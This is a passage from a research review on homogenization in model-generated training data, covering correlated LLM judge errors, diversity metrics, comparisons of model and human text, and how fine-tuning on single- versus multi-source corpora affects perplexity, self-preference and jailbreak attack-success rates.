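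Forecasting has a similar problem with its null baseline. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. Their errors, measured as probability minus outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs of models. Excluding 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed this. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to one forecaster with noise.

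But both errors are measured against the same outcome, so they are correlated even if the forecasts are not. Suppose half the questions resolve yes, and two people who know nothing each pick a probability at random between 0.3 and 0.7. Their picks are independent, but both are too low on every yes and too high on every no, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.95. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore not strong evidence that the models' forecasts are correlated. The human range comes from a 2014 paper, which can't have used these questions. The human forecasters who did answer them were, as a group, much more accurate than any of the models, but the study doesn't report how their individual errors correlate.

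### Judges that share their errors

A panel of judges is supposed to cancel out individual mistakes. How well it does depends on the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors. If there are k judges, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. With ρ at 0.39, the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent, and only 6.8 percent of that shortfall arose because some questions are harder for every model. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong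 9 percent of the time.

Some of those errors may be defensible minority readings, since annotators disagreed on many items. But by the same standard, ten annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer judges on preference pairs, the kind of data that alignment corpora contain. Its open-weight panel has five small models with two prompt styles each, and its frontier panel has GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a panel of 21 judge configurations that label products for online shops.

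| Panel | Mean error correlation | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models, 7 families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 frontier and 5 open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 21 configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The frontier judges were far more accurate than the open-weight ones on general preference pairs (92 percent versus 63 percent), but they tended to make the same errors. On a set of safety preferences, their accuracy fell to 71 percent and their errors correlated at 0.60. It is unclear whether choosing judges from different companies makes their errors less correlated. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, while Kohli found almost no difference (0.44 and 0.39), and the most correlated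 pair in that study was Claude and Gemini. Hossain and colleagues got more independent votes by mixing strong and weak judges than by using the frontier judges alone, but the mixed panel's majority decisions on the general pairs were slightly worse than those of the GPT, Claude and Grok panel.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested a classifier that returns only probabilities, without written reasoning, and found that its errors also overlapped with those of ordinary LLM judges. On the classifier's most confident errors, 96 percent of the LLM judges' verdicts were also wrong, compared with about 50 percent expected if the errors were independent.

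A judge's preference can greatly reduce the diversity of verdicts in a mixed-source corpus. Suppose four generators each write one reply to the expense-claim prompt, and each reply is equally likely to recommend dismissal, a warning, forgiveness or a fine. The judge always picks a warning if there is one and otherwise picks at random. At least one of the four replies is a warning 1 − (3/4)⁴ = 68 percent of the time, so 68 percent of the chosen replies are warnings and each other verdict gets under 11 percent. The effective number of verdicts falls from 4 among the candidates to 2.6 among the chosen replies. The other verdicts appear mostly among the rejected replies, which training pushes the model away from.

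If nine judges share the same lean, replacing a single judge with a panel of all nine doesn't correct it, but makes the label look like the result of nine opinions. Many developers also keep only the pairs on which most judges agree. This filter drops the cases on which judges differ, which are likely to include the contested ones, and keeps the cases on which they share a bias. Hossain and colleagues confirmed that shared errors can pass through such a filter into the training data.

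Judges also favor generators that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models without an answer key. The marks correlated with the similarity between judge and model (0.84 on average), and a weaker correlation remained after controlling for accuracy (0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge). Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B right 71 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 67 percent, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version, 51 percent to 41. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. In a preference corpus, this would skew the chosen replies toward models similar to the judge, however many model families wrote the candidates. Both experiments used questions with right answers, though, and the bias may be larger or smaller on questions without one, such as what to do about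 an employee.

### Why some studies find divergence and others sameness

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten frontier models 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and every pair of models had decisions that correlated at 0.99 or 1.00. This seems to flatly contradict the stress test, but much of the conflict comes from differences in what the two studies counted.

That correlation is probably between the models' totals for ten basic values, since the study's other comparisons use such totals. Two models that each put security first in 300 of the 3,000 dilemmas have the same total even if the 300 dilemmas differ. Zhang and colleagues scored each scenario separately, so their measure would capture those differences. Totals are the right comparison for finding which values a corpus teaches overall, but they are little help in predicting whether a second generator would answer a given prompt differently.

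The cases differ too. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs to force a choice and then slanted two thirds of them, so their 70,000 splits come from deliberately hard cases, not ordinary requests. But conflict can also move models together. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to an abstract questionnaire with their choices in concrete conflicts. On average across values, 7.8 of the ten models shifted a value's priority in the same direction. If each model's direction were random, the average majority would be 6.2, so the shared movement is real but moderate. All ten shifted the same way on tradition and benevolence, and they split five to five on achievement and security.

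People and models seem to have different reasons for their judgments, even when they reach the same verdict. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), human annotators and models judged ethical cases and marked the moral principles behind each judgment. Frontier models chose principles closer to one another's than to the annotators'. For cases about duties, the overlap between people's and models' principles was only 0.235, where 1 means identical sets, and some of the difference occurred when both reached the same verdict. By the distinction in the first section, a pool of frontier models can therefore be less diverse in ideas than in verdicts.

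Finally, the studies differ in which people, if any, they compare models with. The stress test has no human answers, so it can't show whether 12 people would have split on more scenarios than the 12 models did. Chandak and colleagues used 25 physicians, mostly recruited through academic medical centers, who share a profession and much of their training. The Community Alignment study compared its 21 models with national samples of adults. Nearly all the models leaned secular and self-expressive in English. Models could easily be as varied as a panel of doctors about patient autonomy and much narrower than the public about religion. Which comparison matters depends on the prompts in the corpus, so a developer would do best to run the candidate generators and judges on a sample of those prompts and also collect verdicts from some of the people the model is meant to serve.

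## Studies that measure wording and substance in the same texts

Most tests so far applied one kind of measure at a time, and to different texts. Researchers have to apply both kinds to the same texts to learn whether a score for wording can stand in for a reading of the content. Five recent studies do this with teaching materials, book reviews, programs and stories, video comments, and requests to software tools. The two kinds of measure mostly agree when a study compares people with a single model given a plain prompt. They disagree much more often after somebody has tried to make the model's output more varied or has trained the model further.

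None of the five corpora is alignment data, and none of the studies labels the values in a text. The closest measures of a judgment are star ratings and the kind of work a teacher sets, so any conclusion about values is indirect.

### Mathematics problems and essay feedback

In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) had six models write mathematics practice problems and comments on student essays. The human reference was 1,477 problems from a US school curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 experienced English teachers. The models received the same unit descriptions and essays.

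The researchers scored every set with three measures. Two were Self-BLEU, with phrases of up to three words, and the average cosine similarity between embeddings. The third came from education research and sorted the problems into nine types by the work they require. For example, "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" is a compute problem, "Make a dot plot" is a construct problem, and finding the mistake in a student's faulty algebra is an analyze problem. For the comments, the researchers labeled both the revision the teacher wants and how the teacher asks for it. Claude Sonnet 5 assigned the labels, and the researchers agreed with 88 to 96 percent of them in a check of 100 outputs per task.

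They computed the first two scores within each unit or assignment and drew model samples of the same size as the human set. Differences in topic and sample size, which confounded several comparisons in earlier sections, therefore can't explain the results.

The models' mathematics problems were less varied than the human ones on all three measures. Their self-BLEU was 73 to 136 percent higher, depending on the model, and their embedding similarity was 41 to 112 percent higher. About 81 percent of the models' problems were compute problems, compared with 49 percent of the human ones. Compute and construct problems together made up 96 percent of the models' problems, so the effective number of types was at most 1.9, even if the other 4 percent were spread evenly over the remaining seven types. For the human problems, the effective number is between 2.0 and 5.8, depending on how the half that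 are not compute problems are divided among the other types.

The comments followed the same pattern, with mechanical fixes making up 73 percent of the models' comments and 48 percent of the teachers'. Requests to connect ideas or reconsider a claim were rarer from the models. Tan and colleagues scored each model separately, though, so the Self-BLEU and embedding gaps don't show how much pooling all six would have narrowed them.

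### Masking and quality filters

Two problems that differ only in a child's name and a temperature count as different texts. Tan and colleagues therefore also scored masked versions, in which a model replaced such details with tags. In "Jada has a sleeping bag that is rated for 30 degrees," for example, the model replaced "Jada" with a tag for a name and "30" with a tag for a whole number. In the comments, they masked quotations from the essay and any replacement wording the comment proposed.

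Masking raised Self-BLEU for the curriculum's human-written problems from 0.394 to 0.602, so much of their apparent variety also came from names and numbers. The models' gap over the curriculum shrank from 73–136 percent to 25–56 percent, partly because Self-BLEU can't exceed 1, which is only 66 percent above 0.602. In the comments, masking widened the gap in embedding similarity from 27–50 percent to 48–59 percent, because more of the models' variety than the humans' had come from the student's own words and from ready-made rewrites.

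Masking works only if the researcher knows which details are incidental. The numbers in a word problem usually are, but in the prompt about the padded expense claim, "40 dollars" might determine the verdict. Masking the verb in Corpus B would make four different verdicts look the same. In alignment data, researchers can probably mask names and places, but not amounts, ages or relationships.

The other preparation step was a quality filter, because broken text often looks diverse. Three small models judged whether each problem was understandable, solvable and relevant to its unit, and whether each comment was understandable, accurate and useful. People settled the models' disagreements about problems, and a stronger model settled the 37,056 disagreements about comments. The researchers checked 5,000 cases in which the stronger model had overruled the majority of the small models, and agreed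 with it in 96 percent of them.

The filter removed a larger share of the teachers' comments than of the best models'. Practically all of GPT-5.2's comments counted as accurate and useful, compared with only about 88 percent of the teachers'. The researchers read the rejected comments and found that some were invalid, such as "same comment as earlier". Others were legitimate comments of a kind that models rarely write, including personal praise and terse corrections like "comma after to". Removing these narrows the range of human comments used as the reference and makes the models look closer to people than they are. The same could happen with alignment data if the judge treats an unusual but defensible verdict as a mistake.

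### More words for the same tasks

Tan and colleagues then tried two prompts meant to increase variety. Verbalized sampling asks the model for 20 responses with an estimated probability for each. The other prompt, a version of the negatively correlated sampling method from the Community Alignment study, asks for 20 responses that represent diverse instructional values. For the two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these prompts cut Self-BLEU by 33.6 percent and embedding similarity by 28.0 percent on average.

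On mathematics problems, Gemini came close to the curriculum:

| Mathematics problems (lower is more varied) | People | Gemini, plain prompt | Gemini, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | 0.394 | 0.803 | 0.471 |
| Self-BLEU, masked | 0.602 | 0.849 | 0.600 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.347 | 0.536 | 0.342 |
| Embedding similarity, masked | 0.479 | 0.603 | 0.464 |

By every measure except unmasked Self-BLEU, Gemini's problems were at least as varied as the human ones. The labels were less favorable. Under the two prompts, the share of compute problems fell from 81 to 64 percent, closer to the human 49 percent, but problems that ask students to analyze reasoning, connect representations or create something remained about as rare. The vocabulary of interpret problems grew by 91 percent, although these problems remained under 5 percent of the total. These shares are averages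 over several models, so Gemini's own mix may have been better. The reworded metaphor prompts discussed earlier also clearly raised embedding scores without significantly increasing the number of ideas.

In the Community Alignment study, asking for diverse values had a much larger effect on value coverage. This may be partly because coverage doesn't measure how evenly the values are represented, whereas the shares of task types do reflect balance.

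For smaller models, Self-BLEU and embedding similarity sometimes gave opposite results. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote mathematics problems with verbalized sampling, its Self-BLEU rose from 0.771 to 0.870, which means less variety, but its embedding similarity fell from 0.528 to 0.430, which means more. If a developer used only one of these scores, their conclusion about the prompt would depend on which one they chose.

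Supervised fine-tuning on the teachers' comments widened the range of rhetorical strategies and shrank the vocabulary, the opposite of what the diversity prompts did. About 41.5 percent of the fine-tuned models' comments contained a question, compared with 27 percent in the human training data, and criticism and praise were also more common than in the teachers' comments. Within every type of comment, the models used fewer distinct words than the teachers and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often. Many of the new questions were stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?"

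Here a word count would correctly show narrowing, while a count of strategies would correctly show widening. Neither count would detect that only about 75 percent of the comments were still accurate or relevant. Labels can also be misleading, because "Why is this relevant?" counts as a question whether or not it suits the sentence it refers to.

### Topics and perspectives in book reviews

Researchers can derive the categories from texts instead of writing them. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) did this with Goodreads book reviews written before chatbots were common. They took 100 books and 1,500 human reviews of each. For every book, they split 1,000 of the reviews into sentences, embedded the sentences and clustered them with HDBSCAN. Each cluster is an aspect, such as the ending or the writing style. The other 500 reviews served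 as the human comparison.

They then calculated what share of a review's sentences were about each aspect, and used k-means to sort each book's reviews by these shares into five groups, which they call perspectives. One perspective might contain reviews mostly about the prose and pacing, and another might contain reviews mostly about the romance.

Five models reviewed the same books in three ways: with a plain prompt, at a high temperature, and with a different persona for each review. Personas mostly gave the best coverage of aspects, although the two OLMo models did better at the high temperature. The table shows the results with personas.

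| Reviews written with personas | Sentence similarity (lower is more varied) | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.30 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 92.2% | 38.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.44 | 75.6% | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.50 | 69.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.46 | 65.5% | 50.4% |

The human reviews had a sentence similarity of 0.30 and covered 97.6 percent of the perspectives. Gemini's reviews matched them on sentence similarity and covered almost every aspect, but only a third of the perspectives. With the persona prompt alone, ranking the five models by aspects gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by perspectives. With the other two prompts, the smaller OLMo model came first on both measures. Gemini came last on perspectives with all three prompts.

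A likely explanation is that Gemini's reviews together mention every aspect, but each gives the aspects similar emphasis. This would matter in an alignment corpus, where replies could together mention every relevant consideration and still weigh them the same way.

The size of the gap is less certain than the ranking. The held-out human set has 500 reviews per book, while each model wrote 100 per book for the full set of books. A perspective found in 1 percent of reviews has a 99 percent chance of appearing at least once in 500 reviews, but only a 63 percent chance in 100. Unless the human figure comes from a matched sample, part of the gap is due to sample size. The choice of five groups is also arbitrary.

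To check the aspects, Majer and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 four sentences from one cluster and an intruder from another. It found the intruder in 94.6 percent of cases when the four sentences were typical of their cluster and the intruder came from a random one. In the hardest version, with randomly chosen sentences and an intruder from the nearest cluster, it found 72.4 percent, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. They also estimated that the public web crawl used to train the OLMo models contains about 150,000 Goodreads reviews, so a lack of exposure to readers' opinions probably doesn't explain the narrowness.

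The intruder test covers the aspects but not the perspectives built from them. One of its errors also shows a familiar weakness of embeddings. A cluster about must-read books contained both a review urging others to read the book before they die and one questioning why it was on so many lists. A perspective in this study therefore mainly reflects which aspects a review emphasizes, and two reviews with the same perspective could disagree about whether the book is good.

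Star ratings measure a verdict more directly. On a subset of ten books, human ratings averaged 3.52 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 1.30. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's ratings averaged 4.07, with a standard deviation of 0.57. Using personas lowered the model's average to 3.48, almost the human value, but raised the standard deviation only to 0.70. The model's ratings were still bunched in the middle, which the averages alone would not show.

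### Programs that run and stories that read well

Programs are easier to compare than reviews and comments because a computer can check whether two of them do the same thing. For *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 108 open-ended tasks that specify only the input, such as a list of number quadruples, and let the model decide what to compute from it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors on every test input, and two programs had the same meaning if they gave the same output on all of those inputs. The main score, effective semantic diversity, is the number of distinct meanings among the valid programs divided by 32.

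The researchers compared related models, some trained only with supervised fine-tuning and others also with preference tuning, either DPO or reinforcement learning. The table gives the effect of preference tuning as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. Negative values mean less variety, and values beyond 0.8 in either direction count as large.

| Effect of preference tuning on code | All programs | Valid programs only |
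|---|---|---|
| Four-word phrases | −0.83 | −0.05 |
| Structure of the code | −1.30 | −0.32 |
| Embedding distance | −1.86 | −1.39 |
| Behavior of the programs | +0.77 | −1.31 |

When all programs were included, preference tuning made the code look more uniform but increased the number of different things it did, because more of the programs ran. Among valid programs, the difference in phrases and structure nearly vanished, but the preference-tuned models' programs duplicated one another's behavior more. Phrase counts were therefore misleading about the diversity of behavior in both comparisons.

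Broken output can also inflate embedding distance. By this measure, untuned base models were the most diverse, although very few of their programs worked. Su and colleagues' benchmark of embedding measures included no broken output, so it couldn't detect this problem.

For creative writing, Shypula and colleagues used 100 story prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini rate each story's quality and the similarity of pairs. A pair's score is the two quality ratings multiplied together and then by one minus the similarity. Preference tuning made the phrases more varied, the opposite of its effect on code, but made the stories themselves more alike.

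Tulu 3 8B, an openly documented model built on Llama, is typical. With a plain prompt, reinforcement learning raised average story quality from 58.6 to 90.7 percent and cut the judged difference between stories from 60.2 to 24.8 percent. The phrase score rose from 98.5 to 99.1. The statistical effect on the phrase score is large (d = 1.48 over all the models), but it amounts to about half a point on a measure already near its maximum.

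This model's combined score fell only slightly, from 19.8 to 19.0. The paper reports that preference tuning raised the score substantially overall (d = 1.54), but the individual model scores in its appendix show an average drop of about a quarter of a point across the 21 matched pairs of fine-tuned and preference-tuned models. The safer reading is that semantic variety held up in stories because better quality made up for greater sameness.

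Multiplying quality by diversity makes sense for code, where a program that crashes is useless. It is riskier for moral judgment, since there is no test to run that would show whether a reply recommending forgiveness is valid. If a judge rated such replies as low in quality, the measured diversity would also fall, and the judge's preference would look like a property of the corpus.

### One generator or several

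*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the four-way comparison most relevant to mixed-source corpora. The team collected about 1.1 million human comments on 7,574 YouTube videos (news, trailers and technology reviews) from mid-2018 to mid-2019, before chatbots could have written many of them. For each video, they generated comments with one model or with up to about 15, drawn from a pool of 35 models by nine companies. They did this with and without aspects, which are descriptions of what a group of commenters talks about or how they talk, such as technical comparisons in a phone review. In all four settings, the generated comments matched the human ones in length.

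The researchers measured how spread out the comments were, how much of the human range they covered, and how closely their proportions matched the human ones. They measured each of these for meaning (using embeddings), wording and grammar, and tone (using classifiers for sentiment, emotion, humor, sarcasm and similar traits).

| Feature | Spread of the comments, from widest to narrowest |
|---|---|
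| Meaning; wording and grammar | People; several models with aspects, about equal to one model with aspects; several models; one model |
| Tone | People; several models; several models with aspects; one model with aspects; one model |

Mixing several models produced more diversity than using one model on every feature. For meaning and wording, giving a single model a list of aspects increased diversity more than adding models did, and combining the two was only modestly better than using aspects alone. For tone, adding models increased diversity more, but without aspects it also moved the proportions of tones further from those in human texts. Differences in how much of the human vocabulary and grammar each setup covered were not statistically significant. Varying a single model's sampling settings increased diversity very little.

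Part of the benefit of aspects comes from the researchers extracting them from human comments on the same video, which gave the model the topics people had discussed. For newer videos, they had a model guess the aspects from the video's description, and the distance from human diversity was about the same as before. They call for a more systematic test.

Tripto and colleagues also varied the number of models. Diversity rose sharply with the first few models and then leveled off, and models from the same company were more alike than models from different companies. In small sets, comments from the multi-model and aspect-based settings were at least as diverse as human comments, but they lost diversity faster as the sets grew. A developer who inspects only a small sample could therefore overestimate the diversity of a mixed-source corpus.

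They support the case for mixing with a theorem about expected distance, the average distance between two comments drawn at random. Suppose that comments by different models are on average less similar than comments by the same model, by a margin of at least ε. If model k writes a share πₖ of the comments and has an expected distance Dₖ, then

D(pool) ≥ Σ πₖDₖ + (1 − Σ πₖ²) ε

When the models contribute equal shares, ε is multiplied by 0.5 for two models, 0.8 for five and 0.93 for 15, so most of the guaranteed gain comes from the first few models.

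The guarantee covers only the average model, so a mixture can still be less varied than the best model alone. Suppose one model has an expected distance of 0.5 between its own comments, another has 0.1, and comments from different models are 0.55 apart. An equal mixture then has 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.425, which is above the average of 0.3 but below the first model's 0.5. The grammar of pooled news texts, discussed in the first section, showed the same effect in real output. Under a second theorem, a mixture with aspects will beat the best model, but the theorem assumes that each model, when restricted to one aspect, is at least as varied as the most varied unrestricted model, which seems unlikely.

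Human raters also judged ten comments from each setting for thirty videos. They rated several models with aspects close to real commenters on diversity, but found the human comments more natural and authentic. This agrees with the automatic scores, although models do well in sets as small as ten comments. The tone labels and embeddings also don't measure stance, so two threads with equal scores could differ in whether anyone disagreed with the video.

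### Steering by a score and grading by it

All of these measures lose much of their value as evidence if a developer selects texts to raise them. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that openly selects texts this way, and evaluates it partly on other measures. A function-calling agent turns a request like "How much is Apple stock worth?" into a call to a software tool, with arguments such as the stock's ticker symbol. Ordinary synthetic data tends to repeat the best-known values, so Apple's ticker appears very often and obscure ones hardly at all.

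In each round, the system has a model propose several requests, filters out the unrealistic ones, and calculates how much adding each remaining candidate to the corpus would raise a diversity score. The model then receives the scores, revises its instructions and tries again, and the system keeps the best candidates. To measure diversity in the wording of requests, the system combines rankings on eight scores, including the type-token ratio, the compression ratio and the Vendi Score. For arguments, it uses cluster entropy, which is highest when every value falls in a different cluster.

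A simplified version that uses only the Vendi Score shows what can go wrong. Suppose the corpus contains "The manager should warn the employee", and the candidates are "The manager should dismiss the employee" and "A discreet reprimand would be enough". As before, assume that the existing sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the dismissal, which shares its template, and 0.4 with the reworded warning. Adding the dismissal raises the score from 1 to 1.38, while adding the reworded warning instead raises it to 1.84, so the system keeps the reworded warning. After many rounds, the corpus would consist of reworded warnings and have a high Vendi Score. The score could not reveal this problem, because selecting texts by that score caused it.

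The argument results show how much an optimized score can overstate a gain. Greenstein and colleagues compared sets of 20 values with those in ToolAce, an existing synthetic dataset whose arguments they had first diversified with a language model. Their system optimized cluster entropy and reached 4.32, the maximum for 20 items (log₂ 20), while ToolAce scored 3.44. As effective numbers, that is 20 different values against about 11, or nearly twice the variety. They also computed a compression-based distance that the system had not used, and it was only 10 percent higher for their data, at 0.55 against 0.50.

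Four held-back scores measured the wording of requests. The new data beat both existing datasets on three of them, by small but statistically significant margins. On the fourth, cluster entropy, a paraphrased version of ToolAce scored slightly higher, at 10.80 against 10.77. The maximum for 1,793 requests is about 10.81, so this score could hardly separate the datasets.

Holding some scores back from optimization is good practice, but it helps only to the extent that they measure something different from the optimized scores. The system optimized the entropy of sentence structures and the distances between embeddings, while two of the held-back scores were the edit distance between sentence structures and the spread of meanings. If embeddings put two opposite recommendations close together, another formula applied to the same embeddings will have the same error.

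Greenstein and colleagues also ran a stronger test, fine-tuning the same Llama model on each dataset and evaluating it on a public benchmark of tool use. The model scored 85.2 percent when trained on their data, compared with 77.8 percent with ToolAce and 77.1 percent with APIGen, another synthetic dataset. The gain can't be credited to diversity alone, because their data also included harder lists of tools to choose from.

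Alignment data has no pass-or-fail check like whether a tool call works. The closest substitute is to steer selection with one measure and grade the results with labels that the selection process never used, such as verdicts from people or from a judge that took no part in choosing the replies. The Community Alignment experiments didn't meet this standard because they used one judge for both steps.

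## What training on mixed-source data shows

Greenstein and colleagues' last test, training the same model on different datasets, is the most direct way to find out whether a corpus's variety matters. A developer trains one copy of the model on text from a single generator, another on text from several generators and, ideally, a third on text written by people. The developer keeps the prompts, number of examples and training settings the same for every copy, then evaluates them all on the same tests.

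Training a model on a corpus shows what the model learns from it, which a corpus score can only suggest. The model may fail to learn a difference that the scores detect. For example, the models that Agarwal and colleagues trained on survey-based data from five countries kept only 18 percent of the distance between those countries. A model can also learn something that the scores miss, such as to answer dangerous requests after training on harmless ones.

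Variety is only one possible explanation for a difference between a copy of a model trained on mixed-source data and a copy trained on a single source. The mixture may include a generator that writes better or shorter replies than the single source. The single source may also be the model being trained, which already predicts its own style almost perfectly. Separating these effects would require training a copy on each generator's data alone and comparing each one with the copy trained on the mixture.

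### One source, four sources or people

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, started from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 prompts with replies written by people. They kept a tenth of it for testing and had models write new replies to the rest. For a single-source corpus, one Llama 3.1 model answered every prompt. For a multi-source corpus, they split the prompts equally among Llama and three other models, for instance Qwen, Gemma and Falcon. They repeated this with small, medium and large generators, 12 in all. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on these corpora or on the human replies.

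The human replies scored higher on the usual diversity measures. Their lexical diversity, defined as 100 × (1 − Self-BLEU), averaged 89, and the models' averaged about 80. But this score measures repetition within each reply, and the models' replies averaged 243 tokens while people's averaged 79, so length probably explains part of the gap. The semantic score, an average cosine distance between sentences, was 0.971 for people and 0.951 for the models. As with the human and model essays, this score mostly reflects the range of questions, which was the same for people and models.

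Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gives each token, so a perplexity of 7 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 8B had a median perplexity of 1.3 on its own replies, 2.6 on replies by the other small models and 7.0 on the human replies. Training on its own replies therefore gave it little new to learn.

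The table shows what each corpus did to Llama 8B. All its model-written data came from small generators.

| Llama 3.1 8B after training on | Nothing further | Llama's replies | Four models' replies | Human replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on new human text | 8.33 | 11.04 | 6.88 | 4.34 |
| Harmful replies to plain requests | 1.3% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 47.2% |
| Harmful replies to jailbreak prompts | 38.0% | 66.3% | 59.4% | 54.5% |
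| Preference for its own summaries | 0.258 | 0.193 | 0.159 | −0.013 |

Training Llama on its own replies made it worse at predicting human writing, while training it on the four models' replies made it better. Schaffelder and Gatt conclude that mixing sources can reduce distribution collapse, the narrowing of a model's output after training on model-written text.

The evidence that the trained models' own output became more varied is weaker. Differences in semantic diversity were not statistically significant. Lexical diversity within replies was higher after training on four sources than on one. Across replies, which is the comparison that matters for homogenization, the 8B model scored slightly lower with four sources (53.0) than with one (53.7). The 70B model scored higher with mixed sources both within and across replies.

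The single-source corpora all came from Llama models, which had the least varied wording in each size class. Comparing one source with four therefore also compares Llama with other models. A corpus written entirely by Qwen might have done as well as the mixture. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of diversity from the other effects of mixing.

### Refusals and self-preference after training

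To test safety, Schaffelder and Gatt sent the trained models 886 harmful requests. They also combined 40 such requests with 28 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals. Llama 70B rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the percentages here are the shares of replies rated 4 or 5.

After training on the human replies, Llama 8B gave harmful answers to almost half of the plain requests, although Dolly consists of ordinary questions. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that human text shifts the model furthest from its original behavior and so overwrites its safety training. Training on the human replies also lowered the quality of the model's answers to those requests from 4.95 to 2.79 out of 5, so some of the harmful answers were useless.

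With the 70B model, the effect of mixing sources on safety depended on the size of the generators:

| Llama 3.1 70B after training on | Perplexity on new human text | Harmful replies to jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 5.94 | 14.1% |
| One small model / four small models | 6.88 / 5.11 | 64.1% / 39.6% |
| One medium model / four medium models | 5.86 / 4.42 | 21.9% / 28.8% |
| One large model / four large models | 5.71 / 4.86 | 30.1% / 50.8% |
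| People | 3.68 | 48.4% |

Mixing improved the prediction of human text in every row, but it reduced harmful replies only when the generators were small. Schaffelder and Gatt think large models may follow sound but different safety policies, so a mixture contains conflicting signals. They did not test this explanation. The lexical scores of the three size classes did not differ significantly, so they would not have predicted the reversal.

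In the last test, the trained models judged pairs of news summaries. The researchers measured preference for Llama's summaries by subtracting the average score of other writers' summaries from the average score of Llama's. Before fine-tuning, both models clearly preferred Llama's summaries. Fine-tuning on four sources reduced this preference slightly more than fine-tuning on one source, and fine-tuning on human data removed it entirely in the 8B model. But that model then chose every writer, human or machine, between 49 and 51 percent of the time. It may have lost the ability to tell the summaries apart, which would make it useless as a judge even though it was unbiased. After training on human data, the 70B model kept some preference for its own summaries (0.060) and still strongly preferred model-written summaries to human ones.

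### When authorship predicts the label

Llama 8B's own replies were its worst training data on most of these tests, but in the safety experiments in Wang and colleagues' *More is Less*, a model's own replies were the best. Schaffelder and Gatt trained models to imitate replies to ordinary questions, while Wang and colleagues used DPO on pairs of replies to safety-related prompts.

DPO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of its starting point, π₀. For a chosen reply c and a rejected reply r, the loss is

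−log σ( β log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − β log(π(r)/π₀(r)) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a setting. The loss falls whenever the chosen reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, whatever distinguishes them. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen reply, the model can lower the loss on all the pairs at once by sounding more like GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety prompts, changing only where the replies came from. The full pool of eleven sources included the six models themselves, GPT-4o and four larger open-weight models. They sent each trained model 100 harmful prompts. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5, and a rating of 5 counted as a successful attack. A second measure counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals. The table gives the averages over the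 six models.

| Source of the pairs | Attack success, judged by GPT-4o | Attack success, by refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen from the original dataset, rejected by the trained model | 57% | 86% |
| Chosen by a larger model, rejected by the trained model | 55% | 85% |
| Chosen by GPT-4o, rejected by the trained model | 54% | 77% |
| Best and worst from six small models | 28% | 63% |
| Original dataset with human labels | 26% | 74% |
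| Best and worst from all eleven models | 22% | 36% |
| Best and worst from the trained model alone | 14% | 54% |

The first three rows, in which one source wrote all the chosen replies and another wrote all the rejected ones, are much worse than the rest. In the pooled rows, a reward model (a model that scores replies) picked the best and worst reply to each prompt, so the same generator's replies could be chosen or rejected. Expanding the pool from six models to eleven lowered attack success slightly on average. The number of generators therefore seems to matter less than whether a reply's source predicts its label.

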